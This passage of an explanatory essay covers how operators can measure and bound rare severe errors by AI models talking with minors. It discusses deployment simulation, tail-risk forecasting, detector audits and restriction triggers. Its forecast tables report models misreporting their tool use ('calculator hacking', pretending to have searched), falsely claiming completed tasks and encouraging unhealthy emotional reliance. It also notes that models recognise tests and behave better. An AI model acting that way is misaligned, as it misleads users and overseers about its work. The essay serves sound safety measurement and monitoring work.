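| Trials needed with one severe error | 2.4 million | 119 million |
| Time to collect the clean trials from all live traffic | About half a day | 7.5 months |

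The test for minors is also very hard to pass. A system that exactly meets the tolerance would average three severe errors in 75 million conversations, so it would have only a 5% chance of making none and passing. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate about 28 times lower than the tolerance.

These figures assume that the judge finds every error. If it catches only 70% of severe errors in conversations with thirteen-year-olds, as in the example with planted errors, the operator needs about 107 million clean trials instead of 75 million.

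Repeating prompts weakens the evidence further, because answers to the same prompt aren't independent. Suppose the operator collects 1.5 million clean answers by asking 1,500 questions a thousand times each. If each question produces a severe error either nearly every time or almost never, the evidence is closer to 1,500 trials than to 1.5 million, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 500. Real failures can cluster like this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated many variants of school maths problems and found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the failures.

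The test prompts also have to resemble real use. Suppose all severe errors with minors occur in conversations about dieting or distress, and these conversations are a tenth as common in the test as in real traffic. Then 75 million trials without a severe error provide only as much evidence as 7.5 million would if the prompts matched real traffic.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's answer to the problem of unrepresentative prompts is to take them from real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method in June, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. It has five steps:

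1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each known kind of misbehaviour, and use its frequency in the replies as the forecast.
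5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from unsafe help with self-harm to lying about tool use. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

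Replaying conversations also reduces the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

The table compares forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened. The researchers revised these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results.

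| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. This behaviour rarely hurts anyone, but the forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, and that error matters more for a lonely teenager.

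Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, not to changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than predict how users will change.

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Forecasts were more useful when a rate changed substantially. Across three releases, OpenAI had scores on difficult prompts for 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7.

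The researchers calculated that they could detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.00286% of replies. This assumes that their search always finds a behaviour that appears ten or more times among 700,000 conversations, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. There is little evidence that the search is this reliable. It would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but that was the only new misbehaviour in the period and it was fairly common.

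The limit of 0.00286% is about 700 times the invented assistant's tolerable rate for minors. The real gap is larger, because the limit applies to single replies, while the tolerable rate applies to whole conversations. For known behaviours, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages, which is still 125 times the tolerable rate for minors.

The simulation also replaces only one reply in each conversation. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they replaced several replies in early experiments, but their graders looked for violations in a single reply, so they could miss harm that builds up over months.

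### Whose conversations are in the sample

Williams and colleagues don't mention users' ages or report a rate for any particular audience. One of their categories covers sexual content involving minors, but it describes what the model wrote, not who was reading. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes Temporary Chats, which a person who wants to discuss suicide privately might prefer. The sample probably includes some minors, given how many use ChatGPT, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many, or whether the forecasts are as accurate for them as for other users.

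If a tenth of the sampled conversations came from minors, a new behaviour that occurred only with them could appear in nearly 0.03% of their conversations before it crossed the detection limit for the whole sample. An operator should therefore draw a separate and much larger sample of minors' conversations, although replaying what children wrote raises its own privacy concerns. Even if the operator of the invented assistant replayed a full month of minors' traffic and found no severe errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3 in 10 million, 7.5 times the tolerance.

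OpenAI has since used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol and again published no separate forecasts by age. It predicted about the same amount of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5. The two notable predicted changes were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health responses, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also predicted about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task, and found no calculator hacking in the simulation.

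OpenAI picked out these changes with a lenient test that would flag about one category in ten even if nothing had changed. It reported a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. Those figures come from simulating GPT-5.5, a model already in use, so they measure how well the simulation copied the live product rather than how well it predicted a new model. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

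Outside researchers can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll note that about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages. WildChat would therefore be a poor source for testing what happens to a teenager after a hundred messages.

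### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When a test finds no failures, the operator can still measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. A query might get a safe answer on the first attempt and still produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

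The researchers found that these top probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points tend to fall near a straight line, which the researchers extend to shares too small to appear in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe extreme values.

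An invented example shows the effect. The first two rows are measurements from 1,000 test queries, and the last two are forecasts.

| Share of queries at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third each time the share becomes ten times smaller, and the forecasts continue that pattern. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, a model that seemed safe in the test would probably receive at least one query that produces the dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts.

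Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The chance that a whole deployment would produce at least one failure is closer to what an operator wants to know, but forecasts of it based on 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20.

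The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which a new feature or a trend among teenagers could change. Because the line depends on only ten queries, an unlucky sample can also change its slope. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. To stay within that range when forecasting at the minors' tolerance of 1 in 25 million, the operator would need at least 25,000 representative queries from minors. Forecasts are commonly off by a factor of ten, so the operator should rely on one only if it is well below the tolerance.

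Newer methods make rare failures more common during the test and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then weights each of its answers by how likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the original gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In 1,000 attempts, the unsafe version produces about 100 dangerous answers. If each counts for a hundred-thousandth, the estimate is 0.001 in 1,000, or one in a million. This takes 1,000 attempts instead of several million. But the estimate will leave out any mistake that the original makes and the unsafe version never does.

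*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second model by pausing answers partway through and shifting sampling to those that seem most likely to end badly. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies, so a company that builds on someone else's model could use it. But its prompts are artificial, and the paper cautions that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

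So the operator can't expect to prove before release that an error is as rare as the tolerance for minors requires. It can look for large failures, roughly forecast the small ones, and start with a limited number of users. If 1% of the minors who use the assistant get a new model first, they will have 100,000 conversations with it in a month. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about ten severe errors in those conversations, enough for the operator to notice before the other 99% are exposed.

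### A yearly budget for minors

After release, the operator can compare the tolerance with what actually happens. The assistant's 10 million monthly conversations with minors would come from about 240,000 minors who have 500 conversations a year each. Suppose it grows until 10 million minors use it at the same rate. Its yearly budget for them is then

10,000,000 × 500 × 0.00000004 = 200 severe errors

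and, at a harm probability of 0.005, those errors would lead to one serious harm a year.

The operator should track the 200 severe errors rather than wait for the one serious harm they are expected to cause. Even if the assistant made three times as many severe errors as the budget allows, there would be a 5% chance of a year without any serious harm. If it met the budget exactly, there would be an 8% chance of three or more serious harms in a year. The operator may also never hear about a harm, or may learn of it from a lawsuit a year later.

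Reading conversations at random won't reliably find severe errors either. In a million of the minors' conversations, reviewers would expect to find 0.04 severe errors if the assistant were at its error budget, and four if it were at a hundred times that rate. Random samples can measure common problems such as overrefusal, but to find severe errors, the operator needs a detector that scans every conversation and passes the most suspicious ones to human reviewers. If the detector flagged one conversation in 100,000, reviewers would have about 960 to read each week.

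Reviewers also have to assign each error to the right audience. In the earlier calculation, nearly 90% of the error rate for minors came from minors the system had mistaken for adults. Those errors would count against the adults' budget in the logs, so reviewers should check every severe error for signs of the user's age, whichever policy the system applied.

### What a detector misses

An audit of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, shows how hard these errors are to count. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them, to find out how often someone mentioned suicide or self-harm and received no crisis resources from either Ash or a separate classifier that displays a banner. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

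A language model judged each conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly containing such a risk. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found a real risk in 80. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of them without the classifier's help, which is a good reason to have two independent safeguards. The remaining three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

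The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. But at least 264 of the 800 contained no risk, so the failure rate among flagged conversations that involved a real risk was at least 0.56% (three of at most 536). The three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations.

All of these figures are lower bounds, because the psychologists read none of the 19,200 conversations that the judge hadn't flagged. Even if they had read a random 500 of them and found no failures, there could still have been about 115 among the rest, by the rule of three. The two halves of the audit also aren't comparable, because the psychologists read any of the 10,000 September 2025 conversations that received at least one flag in four judgements, but read those from December only if they received at least three. All three failures came from September, but the psychologists may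 have missed some in December because of the stricter rule.

A missing hotline number is also not always a severe error. In one of the three cases, Ash gave no number but urged the user to contact another person, and the user committed to doing so. The audit also didn't cover dangerous advice, which can appear even in a conversation that includes a hotline number.

The operator of the invented assistant can correct its count of severe errors using either planted errors or outside reports. Suppose its reviewers have confirmed 63 severe errors with minors by the end of June. If the detector catches 70% of planted errors, the true number is about 90, just under half the yearly budget. But if parents, users and clinicians have also reported 12 genuine severe errors, and the detector had found only six of them, that suggests it catches half of real errors and the true number is about 126.

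Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the second estimate could be closer to the truth. Even that estimate could be too low, because people tend to report obvious errors that the detector also finds. Twelve reports are too few to decide between the two estimates. Until it has more evidence, the operator should act on the higher one, because children would bear the harm if it wrongly assumed that the budget was intact.

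### When to restrict the system

An error budget protects people only if the operator has decided in advance what to do as errors accumulate. The table gives one possible set of triggers.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One severe error followed by death or serious injury | Restrict the topic the same day and investigate |
| Seven confirmed severe errors in a week | Undo the latest change to the model or its rules |
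| Three similar severe errors in a month | Apply the protected policy on that topic to everyone |
| More than half the budget spent by the end of June | Release no change that loosens the rules |
| An estimated 200 severe errors | Restrict the topics that cause most of them until they are repaired |

The weekly trigger has to allow for chance. If the assistant is exactly on budget and the detector catches 70% of errors, reviewers will confirm about 2.7 a week. They will confirm seven or more by chance in about one week a year. If a bad update triples the error rate, they have a 70% chance of reaching seven in any given week, so the operator would probably notice within two weeks. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but would also undo harmless updates more often. The independent audits that California will require every two years are far too infrequent to catch a bad update that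 quickly.

The operator can get an earlier warning by watching for near misses. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on live traffic too. If each week's most dangerous queries are getting closer to producing a severe error, the operator can tighten the rules before one occurs. Live data would also reduce the problem of test queries that no longer resemble real ones.

Most of the responses in the table apply to a topic or a recent change rather than the whole assistant. If the assistant prevents one serious harm in every million conversations with minors, as assumed earlier, it prevents 5,000 a year at this scale. Closing it to minors would give up that benefit to avoid a few serious harms a year. Restricting fasting advice would give up much less. But if the operator can't tell which topic is causing the errors, or a new model is failing on many topics at once,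 the operator should go back to the previous model.

Lifting a restriction requires evidence that the repair worked, but the restriction stops new evidence from coming in. The operator can instead replay old conversations with the repaired model. Suppose one in 1,000 of the minors' conversations concerned fasting, or 5 million a year, and these had been producing 20 severe errors a year. If the operator replayed each of those 20 conversations a thousand times and the model never repeated the error, its chance of repeating it in any one of them would be below about 0.3%. To show that the error rate across all fasting conversations had fallen from 4 per million to below 1 per million, the operator would have to replay 3 million different ones, more than seven months' worth, without a severe error.
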